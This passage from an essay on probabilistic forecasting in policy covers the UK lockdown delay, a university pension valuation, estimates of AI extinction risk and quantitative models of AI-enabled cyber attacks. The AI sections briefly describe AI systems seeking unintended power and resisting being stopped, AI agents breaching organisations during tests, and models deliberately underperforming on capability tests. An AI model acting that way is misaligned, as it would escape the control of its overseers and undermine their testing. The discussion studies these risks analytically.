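Derbyshire, who would replace probability with Shackle's potential surprise, blames the delay on the decision to model the epidemic before acting. He argues that nobody could have known the rate of transmission at the start, and that waiting permanently removed the option of containing the virus with little harm. Yet his evidence for the damage done by waiting is the modelled figure of 23,000. He reasons that because infections grow exponentially, a two-week delay may have led to the loss of "many more than 50,000 lives".

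This extrapolation is too high for England's first wave. If 23,000 is 48% of the deaths in that wave, there were about 48,000 in total, and acting one week earlier would have left about 25,000. If acting another week earlier had prevented 48% of those, it would have saved a further 12,000 people, for a total of about 35,000. Derbyshire can reach a figure well above 50,000 only by including other parts of Britain or later waves.

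A critic can, without contradiction, trust a model fitted to a year's data more than one fitted to a few hundred cases. But the 23,000 figure is harder to check than the forecasts Derbyshire criticises, because nobody can observe what would have happened if Britain had locked down a week earlier. Anyone who uses the figure has to accept that models can inform decisions about unique events.

Defenders of probability can argue that the advisers relied too much on a central estimate. Suppose that in early March they had given a 25% chance to a doubling time of three days, 50% to five days and 25% to seven. The five-day estimate implies that infections would grow sevenfold in two weeks. The expected growth across all three is nearly elevenfold, because the three-day case contributes so much. A full probability model would therefore have given the advisers a stronger case for acting early than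 the central estimate did. The Inquiry's evidence fits this reading better than Derbyshire's, since the Inquiry praised SAGE's advice but found the government's lack of clear objectives had made that advice less effective.

### The university pension scheme

The Universities Superannuation Scheme (USS) promises staff at many British universities an income for life, so it may still be paying today's youngest lecturers in the 2080s. At least every three years, its trustee has to estimate whether the scheme has enough money. The trustee forecasts the pensions due in each year t, written Bₜ, and discounts them at an assumed return r:

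Value of promised pensions = Σ Bₜ/(1 + r)ᵗ

A pension payment of £1 million due in forty years is valued at £453,000 today if the discount rate, r, is 2%, but only £307,000 if r is 3%. Suppose a scheme has assets of £70 billion and must pay £2.3 billion a year for sixty years, with all figures adjusted for inflation.

| Assumed annual return | Value of promised pensions | Reported balance |
|---|---|---|
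| 2.0% | £80.0 billion | £10.0 billion deficit |
| 2.5% | £71.1 billion | £1.1 billion deficit |
| 3.0% | £63.7 billion | £6.3 billion surplus |
| 3.5% | £57.4 billion | £12.6 billion surplus |

Raising the assumed return by one percentage point turns a £10 billion deficit into a £6.3 billion surplus, although the scheme's assets and the pensions it owes are unchanged.

The scheme's own balance changed by even more between its 2020 and 2023 valuations.

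| | 31 March 2020 | 31 March 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Assets | £66.5 billion | £73.1 billion |
| Value of promised pensions | £80.6 billion | £65.7 billion |
| Reported balance | £14.1 billion deficit | £7.4 billion surplus |
| Contributions that followed, as a share of salary | 31.4% | 20.6% |

The scheme's 2020 valuation was dated eight days after the lockdown began, just after share prices had crashed. After that valuation, the scheme cut the pensions that university staff would earn from April 2022, and staff went on strike repeatedly. After the 2023 valuation, the scheme reduced contributions and, from April 2024, restored the earlier terms.

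Assets rose by only £6.6 billion between the two dates. The other £14.9 billion of the change came from the lower value put on the promised pensions. That value fell mainly because the trustee based its assumed return on British government bond yields, which rose by about three percentage points.

Kay and King use the scheme as an example of a model that relies on invented numbers, because nobody knows what pay, inflation and investment returns will be decades from now. Ordinary statistics supports their point about returns. Suppose a fund's returns typically vary by 12 percentage points from year to year, and the process behind them never changes. After a hundred years of records, the standard error of the average return is still 1.2 points. That is more than the one-point change that turned the deficit into a surplus in the example, and in reality the process may also change.

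Chivers objects that people cannot decide how much to save for a pension without using numbers. He is right that a contribution rate is a number, but trustees can choose one without believing any single estimate of the deficit. They could publish the scheme's balance under several assumed returns and adjust contributions gradually as results come in. Kay and King prefer to start with a reference narrative, their term for the story of how people expect things to go. This might help trustees see what the scheme depends on, such as universities continuing to recruit students, but they would still have to choose a contribution rate.

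The swing between 2020 and 2023 partly reflected a real change in the cost of securing the pensions, because when bond yields rise, a scheme can buy more future income with the same money. If the scheme had held only bonds that matched its pensions, its assets would have lost value along with its liabilities and the balance would have moved much less. But it held a large share of its money in company shares and other investments. The law also requires trustees to make cautious assumptions, so a reported deficit does not mean that they expect the money to run out. The valuation was therefore a reasonable estimate of the cost of securing the pensions on that day's terms, but a poor reason to change people's pensions for decades.

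### How far three cases can take the argument

These three decisions are not a random sample of policymaking. Kay and King chose the raid and the pension scheme to illustrate their argument, and the lockdown is so well documented partly because so many people died. Few people write about cases in which an adviser gives a probability of 70%, a minister acts on it and the project turns out as expected. We therefore cannot infer from these three decisions how often numerical probabilities improve policy.

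These cases are better evidence against sweeping claims. The pension scheme's precise figure depends on an assumption nobody can check for decades, so putting a number on something doesn't always make it clearer. The raid shows that "I don't know" isn't always enough, because Obama had to distinguish one house from millions of others. A government could find out which problem is more common by recording its advisers' probabilities and reasons before a few hundred decisions, then having outsiders review a random sample several years later.

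## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

Nobody can check estimates of the probability of human extinction the way a government can check its advisers' probabilities after a few hundred decisions. People still estimate the probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause it. The fear is that future systems will become more capable than people, pursue goals their makers never intended and resist attempts to stop them, or that somebody will use such systems to make a devastating weapon. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates ranging from below 0.01% to 99.9%, by the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy respectively. Researchers produce such estimates with surveys, forecasting tournaments and chains of conditional probabilities.

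### Surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run the best-known survey of AI researchers four times since 2016. One question asks for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", with no deadline. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, reports the latest round, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 18.3%, up from 5% and 16.2% in 2023. Many people answer in round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from 5% to 10%. The smaller rise in the mean suggests that researchers changed their minds much less than the doubled median implies.

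Only about 10% of the researchers AI Impacts invited replied. The answers also depend on the wording. In the 2023 round, Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance, depending on the question. In the 2024 round, researchers gave machines a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but a 50% chance of automating every occupation only by 2098. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain, even allowing for differences in definition.

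Estimates depend even more on who answers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard, asked nearly the same question as the researchers, gave a median between 40% and 60%. Most of them presumably came because they were already worried about the subject. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models answered the researchers' question. Their answers agree with the latest survey, but this adds little evidence because the models were trained on human-written text, probably including reports of earlier surveys.

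### A chain of five steps

An analyst can also break the disaster into steps and estimate the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened. Multiplying the estimates gives the probability of the whole sequence. Here is an illustrative chain for the years up to 2100.

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers build AI that outperforms people at nearly all work | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
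| Firms and governments let it act with little supervision | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Some systems seek power that nobody meant to give them | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| People fail to regain control | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| Everybody dies | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Product | 0.9% | 2.9% | 8.9% |

Every number is within 20 percentage points of the middle one in its row, but the highest product is about ten times the lowest. The product reaches either extreme only if the analyst errs in the same direction at every step. If her errors were unrelated, they would partly cancel, and the product would typically be wrong by a factor of about 1.7. But someone who expects governments to react in time will probably choose low numbers at several steps.

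The chain also describes only one route to extinction. If the analyst adds a 1% chance that terrorists use AI to design a virus that kills everyone, the middle total rises to about 3.9%. If she instead thinks of a sixth step that must also go wrong and gives it a probability of 0.7, the middle total falls to 2.0%.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith used a chain of this kind and arrived at more than 10%. According to *How likely is extinction from superintelligent AI?*, reviewers who used the same chain reached different probabilities. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) proposes a chain of four conditional probabilities, which nobody has yet asked experts to estimate, as far as its authors know. One of its illustrative scenarios uses 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 to get 0.38%, which is the correct result if the last two steps are alternative routes (0.2 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.9 × 0.9)). This figure matches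 the superforecasters' median in a 2022 tournament, but many other sets of four numbers also give 0.38%, so the match is not evidence that these four are right.

### The 2022 tournament and what came after

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, quote the participants' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*.

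| Group | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0% | 0.38% | 1% |

The experts' median estimate was about eight times the superforecasters', but the experts disagreed even more among themselves, with an upper quartile 48 times the lower.

Four months of discussion barely moved either side, although the organisers rewarded participants for sharing their best arguments. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if the participants were Bayesians carefully weighing evidence. They think participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views because a wrong forecast couldn't embarrass them for decades. Those most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future, and overestimated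 how worried others were. This explains why the two sides didn't converge, but it doesn't show which was closer to the truth.

The organisers have since checked the forecasts for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that have known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across this result and three AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6% and the superforecasters 9.7%.

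The experts did better on the AI questions, but this is weak evidence about extinction risk. The four results all reflect the same rapid improvement in AI, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Faster progress also mainly affects the first step of the chain. A superforecaster who raised her probability for that step from 0.60 to 0.95 would raise her final estimate by about 60%, which would close little of the eightfold gap. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and participants' accuracy was not clearly related to how worried they were about long-term risks. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend.

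Later estimates look closer together than they are because they describe different events. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a panel survey from May and June 2026. The panel considered an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. In the slow scenario, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Metaculus, in the table below, is a forecasting website.

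| Who, and when | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment, no deadline | 10% (median) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI by 2100 | about 3% (mean) |
| Expert panel, 2026, slow progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 2% (median) |
| Expert panel, 2026, rapid progress | AI catastrophe kills over 10% of people by 2100 | 10% (median) |

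"Catastrophe" can also mean something much smaller. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025. The experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if current practices continue. The study's examples of catastrophe were a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, and the world has survived many such events.

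### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments should not base policy on any estimate of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. They know of three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and think all three fail in this case.

A forecaster can estimate the probability of an event by counting how often it happened in a reference class, a set of similar past cases. People have suggested animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as reference classes for an AI catastrophe, but we can't infer from any of them whether people will lose control of a superhuman machine. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that reference classes are always imperfect, and that an AI catastrophe differs from other forecast events in degree.

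A forecaster can also rely on a tested theory. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can estimate how often large ones occur. Physics and data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact must be to ruin agriculture worldwide. The outcome of AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern the technology, and nobody has a comparable theory of either.

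Finally, a forecaster's record may not be enough to justify her estimate. If someone who was good at predicting elections announced that aliens would land within a year, her record would convince nobody. Narayanan and Kapoor add that it is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether a forecaster exaggerates rare risks. They illustrate this with the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. A perfect score is 0, and worse scores are more negative.

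Suppose each of 1,000 events has a true probability of 0.1%. Forecaster F says 0.1%, while forecaster G never goes below 1%. Each time an event does not happen, F scores about 0.009 better than G. Each time one does, G scores 2.3 better than F. Over all 1,000 events, F can expect to finish only about 6.7 points ahead, although G has exaggerated every risk tenfold.

In Narayanan and Kapoor's own example, the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each forecaster answers a different set of questions. Both know every probability exactly, but G never forecasts below 1%. This affects only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other questions outweighs the resulting difference in scores. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, and about a trillion under the Brier score. These numbers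 grow roughly as 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶, where ε is G's lowest forecast (here 0.01).

These totals are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If they answered the same questions, they would score identically whenever the true probability was above 1%, so luck on those questions would cancel. About 100,000 questions would then be enough under either score, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a probability below 1%. The fault can therefore be detected, but only with enough questions about rare events. Extinction from AI has no comparable cases, and this is a more serious problem than the scoring.

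Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who think AI could transform the world are more likely to study it, and forecasters who are unsure where in a range the probability lies have a reason to report the upper end, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes underestimates of rare events. The second point is weaker than it seems, because a figure near the upper end can be the correct one to use in an expected-utility calculation. If a forecaster thinks that 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right, the correct figure is their average, about 0.5%, which is close to the upper end in ratio terms.

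### Replies

A government that declines to estimate the risk still has to decide whether to restrict AI. Suppose a rule would remove a tenth of the risk of extinction, and the government values eight billion lives at $1 million each. If the rule costs $100 billion, it is worth adopting if the probability of extinction is above 0.0125%. If it costs $10 trillion, the threshold is 1.25%. The median expert and the median superforecaster would therefore agree on the cheaper rule but disagree on the more expensive one. A rough range of probabilities is enough to decide on the cheaper rule. But nobody has a good basis for saying that the rule would remove a tenth of the risk, and Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly object to that number as well.

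Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. They also oppose restricting AI development, which they think would probably increase the danger. A reader commenting below the essay objects that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restrictions are unnecessary, and they should also check that their policies would work if the risk is high. The objection is sound, though Narayanan and Kapoor also give a political reason for caution, that a government must be able to justify limits on freedom to the people affected. This puts the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but it isn't evidence that the danger is small.

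Giving numbers also helps people discover that they disagree. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the chance of disaster at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor use this to show that people interpret the same number very differently. But if she had said only that she was optimistic, her listeners might have assumed that she agreed with them. Researchers can also use numbers to find out why people disagree. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that many had little familiarity with the main ideas in AI safety. According to *The Economics of p(doom)*, the same research found two camps, one that sees AI as a tool people can control and another that sees it as an agent they can't.

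Some people who give high estimates admit that they have no method. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said in September 2026 that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but that 10% seemed "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Evan Hubinger, who works on AI safety at Anthropic, put the chance above 10% over the same period, according to L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). *The AI Risk Spectrum* argues that even subjective estimates are important for setting priorities when no objective probability is available. Karger and colleagues, who ran the tournament, acknowledge that even skilled forecasters are limited in how well they can anticipate unprecedented events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*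 (2026) warns that expert surveys suffer from selection effects and depend heavily on how researchers frame the question. Hinton's remark is a good reason to take the danger seriously, but not a reason for a government to plan for 10% instead of 3%.

### Extinction and nearer forecasts

The critics' denial that there is a basis for the probabilities applies more strongly to extinction than their other two denials. Estimates of extinction have no close reference class, no tested theory and no relevant record behind them. The denial that anyone can list the outcomes applies less directly, because "extinct by 2100" and "not extinct by 2100" is a complete list. It does apply to chains, which leave out routes to extinction that nobody has thought of. Change also matters, because a frightening forecast may lead governments to prevent what it predicted. But change can't make past frequencies obsolete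 here, because forecasters of extinction have none.

Forecasts of AI progress over the next few years have a much better basis, because forecasters can use trends and soon find out whether they were right. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected AI to succeed by 2030 on 80% of software tasks that take a human expert eight hours, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. The panel also forecast how long the tasks AI could do at that success rate would be at the end of 2026, so some of its forecasts can be checked soon.

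The main danger here is that the trend could change, for example if AI systems speed up AI research. The 2022 forecasters had already underestimated how fast AI would improve. A well-defined question may also measure the wrong thing. Metaculus users once gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little for policy.

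The next group of tournament questions will have answers in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the experts will again look more accurate about the speed of AI progress, but the result will provide little evidence about whether people can keep control of the AI they have built.

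## Quantitative models of specific AI risks

Some narrower AI risks are easier to study than human extinction. For example, criminals already extort money from companies, so researchers can ask how much more these criminals would extort with the help of AI. Several groups have begun to build probability models of such risks, partly because governments now expect developers to have these models.

Developers who sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to model and estimate the "systemic" risks of their most advanced models. These risks include cyber attacks, biological weapons and loss of human control. The Code calls for "state of the art" methods but does not define them. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026) reported that there was still no consensus on what the state of the art is. A developer therefore can't be sure whether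 its risk model is good enough.

Most developers test whether an AI model can do something dangerous and add safeguards if it can. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) object that this measures a source of risk and not the risk itself, which also depends on the attackers, their targets and how much damage an attack would do.

### From a benchmark score to a loss in dollars

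Murray and colleagues published their method in December 2025. A companion report, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), applies it to cyber crime and espionage.

Analysts first choose which pathways to harm they will model. Each pathway combines a type of attacker, a type of target and a method of attack. For cyber attacks, the categories give 560 combinations. The researchers kept nine, ranging from amateurs sending fraudulent emails to states spying on other governments. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past and that AI would make noticeably easier.

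They then split each pathway into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. They also split each attempt into stages, such as getting into a network and moving through it, and assumed that an attacker must succeed at every stage.

Next they estimated each number for a world without useful AI, using crime statistics, incident reports and advice from specialists. As a check, they gave a reviewer twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one reviewer.

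To add the effect of AI, the researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. They ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts how likely a gang would be to get through a given stage using an AI that could solve a particular task but none harder. Each expert gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two. The experts then discussed and revised their answers.

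Each expert had to make 50 such estimates for a single scenario. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who agreed to take part worked on one scenario, in which criminals attack small firms. To cover all nine scenarios, the researchers also asked an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds.

Finally, a computer picks one expert at random, draws a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculates the annual damage. It repeats this many times to produce a distribution of possible annual damage.

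Here is a small example with invented numbers, in which gangs lock the files of small firms and demand a ransom.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Gangs | 100 | 120 |
| Attempts per gang each year | 20 | 30 |
| Probability of getting into the network | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Probability of taking control, once inside | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Probability of locking the files, once in control | 0.8 | 0.8 |
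| Successful attacks each year | 240 | 691 |
| Damage per successful attack | $500,000 | $600,000 |
| Expected annual damage | $120 million | $415 million |

AI raises none of the numbers used for the gangs by more than half, but the expected damage more than triples because the increases multiply. Suppose two experts disagree only about how often gangs with AI would get into a network, with one estimating 0.32 and the other 0.6. About half of the simulation's runs would show annual damage of $332 million and the other half $622 million, so a reader could see the disagreement.

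Some of the model's implications for policy hold even if its total is wrong. Halving any one factor halves the damage, so a government can look for the factor that is cheapest to halve.

In the cyber report, Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems of October 2025 increased expected damage in seven of the nine scenarios. In the scenario that both human and simulated experts assessed, their probabilities differed by 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The human estimates could imply an increase in total risk more than ten times as large as the simulated ones. Simulated experts also sometimes predicted that an AI would help attackers less if it could solve a harder task, even though the researchers had told them it could solve all the easier ones too.

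The researchers recommend against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. That is sensible, because a tenfold disagreement about the best-studied scenario is larger than most effects a regulator would want to measure.

### Bayesian networks and intolerable risk

A regulator may care less about expected damage than about whether a risk has become intolerable. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to judge this. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain facts joined by arrows, in which the probability of each fact depends on the facts whose arrows point to it.

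Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an AI has a 30% chance of being able to carry out a whole cyber attack without help. Annual losses have a 20% chance of exceeding $1 billion if it can and a 2% chance if it can't, so the overall chance is 7.4%. The developer then runs a test that 80% of capable systems and 10% of others pass. If the AI passes, the chance that it is capable rises to 77%, and the chance of losses above $1 billion rises to 16%.

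If the government has set its limit at 10%, the developer must now act. A defence that halved the 20% figure would bring the overall chance down to 8.2%, below the limit. The network can also be used to reason from losses back to the AI's capability. If losses above $1 billion occurred before anyone had run the test, there would be an 81% chance that the AI was capable.

Both methods use Bayesian networks. Murray and colleagues use them to store scenarios that follow the steps of particular attacks in detail, and they estimate a loss in dollars. Jackson and colleagues want to represent the wider system, including defences, and to monitor how close it is to a limit, which takes many more numbers. A fact that depends on ten others, each either true or false, needs 1,024 probabilities, one for every combination. The arrows in a standard Bayesian network also can't form a circle, so it can't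 directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

The Bayesian-network proposal is also at an earlier stage. Its main example is fraudulent email, and Jackson and colleagues describe the numbers in such a network as experts' "plausible ranges rather than calibrated frequentist probabilities". They add that statistics cannot determine where to set the limit. Society has to decide that, and the people who bear the risk usually have little say over the companies that create it.

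### What 22 experts found missing

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop with 22 experts. Two of its three lead authors helped develop the Bayesian-network method and the third led work on the scenario method, so its account of these methods' weaknesses is more persuasive than a rival's would be.

One weakness is the data. Databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI played a part in an attack, and different sources report very different figures for damage. The problem will get worse once most attackers use AI, because nobody will be able to observe what attacks would have looked like without it. Researchers may then have to recruit volunteers and give only some of them an AI.

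Participants thought that many current methods may give only a lower bound on the risk, because they model only some of the ways harm could occur. A lower bound above the legal limit is a good reason to stop a release, but one below the limit does not show that the release is safe. The result is a lower bound only if the estimates for the modeled scenarios aren't too high.

Validating these models is even harder. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but the catastrophes these models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing parts of a model instead. In the ransom example, researchers could run a trial to see whether AI raises the chance of getting into a network from 0.3 to 0.4. The trial would need about 350 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and it would test only one number in the model for one AI system.

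Participants agreed that modellers should update their models when new evidence appears, such as the release of a much more capable AI or a new kind of attack, and not only on a fixed schedule. They also expected researchers to need several models of the same risk. Two models might give different estimates of annual damage but rank the same defence above another, and that ranking may be all a government needs to know. This is a good argument for using several models to choose between defences, but agreement is weaker evidence when the models share assumptions. In their paper on the scenario method, Murray and colleagues concede that two methods can agree and both be wrong.

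### Pathways that nobody listed

The objection that people cannot list every outcome applies to these models. Suppose an attacker can get into a network by tricking an employee, which works 30% of the time, or through a software flaw, which works 20% of the time. If the two are independent, an attacker who tries both gets in 44% of the time. Engineers often add a "leak" term for routes they have not modelled. A leak of 10% would raise the total to about 50%. Murray and colleagues set their leak term to zero for simplicity, which amounts to giving Shackle's residual hypothesis a probability of zero. They acknowledge that they have not included every route.

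They partly avoid the problem by asking broader questions where attackers' methods vary widely. An expert estimating whether a state could get into a network at all can allow for unfamiliar methods without naming them.

Recent incidents provide a small check on the nine published cyber scenarios. OpenAI reported that its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, and Anthropic reported that its models breached three organisations during misconfigured tests. None of the scenarios fits these events, because every scenario starts with a human attacker.

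However, experts had suggested AI agents as a new kind of attacker, and Murray and colleagues mentioned this in December 2025. They admitted that their selection favoured familiar attacks, but thought this might be justified because novel ones were probably a fairly small part of the risk over the next 12 months. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, had also used loss of control over a powerful AI agent as an example of an event to analyse. The incidents therefore show that researchers had not quantified a risk they could imagine. They do not show that such attacks account for a large share of total damage, so Murray and colleagues could still be right that the share is small.

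Two attacks from 2025 fit the list much better. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used AI to extort money from 17 organisations. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI carry out 80–90% of the tactical work in an espionage campaign. But Anthropic had reported both before the nine scenarios appeared, so the match is not evidence that the list can be used to anticipate new attacks.

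### Extreme losses, fast change and people who respond

The scenario method probably underestimates fat-tailed losses, as Murray and colleagues accept. They describe quantities such as damage with a distribution that has a fixed minimum a, most likely value m and maximum b. Its average is (a + 4m + b)/6. If damage per attack is at least $100,000, most likely $300,000 and at most $2 million, the average is $550,000. If one attack in 1,000 instead spreads out of control and costs $1 billion, the average rises to about $1.55 million, and nearly two-thirds of it comes from an event that the original range excluded.

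Murray and colleagues recommend modelling extreme losses separately. This is the right approach, but Taleb's warning about rare events applies, because records of ordinary attacks may give no basis for modelling the one attack in 1,000 that causes extreme losses.

AI also improves faster than researchers can collect data about its effects. The best scores on Cybench rose from about 20% to about 60% during 2025, while many of the crime statistics behind the models covered the previous two or three years. The modellers therefore link risk to benchmark tasks instead of to a particular AI. When a developer releases a new system, an analyst can find the hardest task it solves and use the estimates experts have already made for it.

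This is the most useful idea in the method, but once an AI solves every task, the benchmark can't distinguish it from a much more capable one. The estimates also assume that firms' defences haven't changed since the experts answered.

Attackers also learn from their failures. An attacker with a 1% chance of success on each of 100 independent attempts gets in at least once 63% of the time. If each failure raises the chance of success on the next attempt by 0.02 percentage points, the attacker gets in 87% of the time. Touzet and colleagues warn that models which treat attempts as independent can underestimate the risk for this reason. Defenders learn too, so these models could also overestimate it. Modellers can include this learning, but they then need many more estimates, and the workshop participants doubted that the field has enough resources to keep even simple models up to date.

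Developers may also respond to the risk model. If a high test score leads to expensive safeguards, a developer has a reason not to search hard for dangerous abilities, much as some banks had a reason to prefer risk models that let them hold less capital. An AI might also deliberately do badly on a test. Murray and colleagues expect that uncertainty about such hidden abilities would outweigh every other factor if they included it in their models.

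The Bayesian network can account for careless testing. If the AI in that example failed the capability test, the chance of losses above $1 billion would fall from 7.4% to 3.6%. But if testing were so careless that only 40% of capable systems passed, a failure would lower the chance only to 6.0%. To address this, the workshop participants proposed having independent organisations check developers' models and forbidding any organisation from auditing a developer to which it also sells services.

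### Alternatives that use fewer probabilities

A government can prepare for AI-enabled attacks without estimating how likely they are. It could require hospitals to show that they can treat patients for a month without their main computers. This stress scenario is useful whatever causes the failure, including causes nobody has listed. But somebody has to choose how long a failure hospitals should prepare for, and the usual reason for choosing a month over a year is that a year-long failure seems too unlikely to justify the cost of preparing for it.

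Engineers also rely on safety margins, for example by building a bridge to carry several times its expected load. Touzet and colleagues found that the nuclear, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine industries all combine fixed guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for other risks. The researchers want the same for AI, but guarantees are hard to give because developers train AI systems instead of designing each part, and cannot fully explain how the systems work. A developer could still leave a margin by restricting a system well before it reaches a dangerous level of ability. The margin needed depends on how likely the next version is to jump past it.

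Capability thresholds, which most large developers already use, need no estimate of annual damage. Jackson and colleagues criticise the thresholds' vague wording, such as "meaningful" or "significant" help to attackers. A few are more exact. The AI company Magic's thresholds, for instance, include a tenfold cut in an expert attacker's costs. However, any threshold rests on a judgement that harm becomes too likely above it.

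The choice of baseline also matters, because many developers compare a new system with existing AI rather than with a world without AI. If five successive systems each raise expected losses by 10%, each looks only slightly worse than the last, but together they raise losses by 61%.

Another approach, called robust decision-making, is to test each policy under many assumptions and look for one that does tolerably well under all of them. Suppose a government is deciding how a developer may release a powerful AI. The table shows invented net benefits in billions of dollars.

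| Policy | AI helps attackers little | AI helps them a lot, defenders adapt quickly | AI helps them a lot, defenders adapt slowly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone | +10 | +2 | −30 |
| Release to approved users | +7 | +4 | −4 |
| Delay for a year | −2 | −1 | 0 |

Release to approved users is at most $4 billion worse than the best policy under the same assumptions. A delay can be $12 billion worse, and release to everyone can be $30 billion worse. The government can therefore choose release to approved users without deciding which assumptions are most likely, and people who disagree about AI can accept the choice for different reasons.

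Adding another scenario to the table can change the answer. Suppose criminals might steal the AI from an approved user, in which case the approved-user policy would cost $25 billion and a delay would cost nothing. By the same test, the government should now delay. An analyst could invent a disaster that rules out any policy, so whether to include the theft depends on whether it is likely enough to take seriously.

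As with the plant, a rough probability may be enough to decide. If the three original columns are equally likely when no theft occurs, and the chance of theft is below about 12%, releasing to approved users has a higher expected value than delaying.
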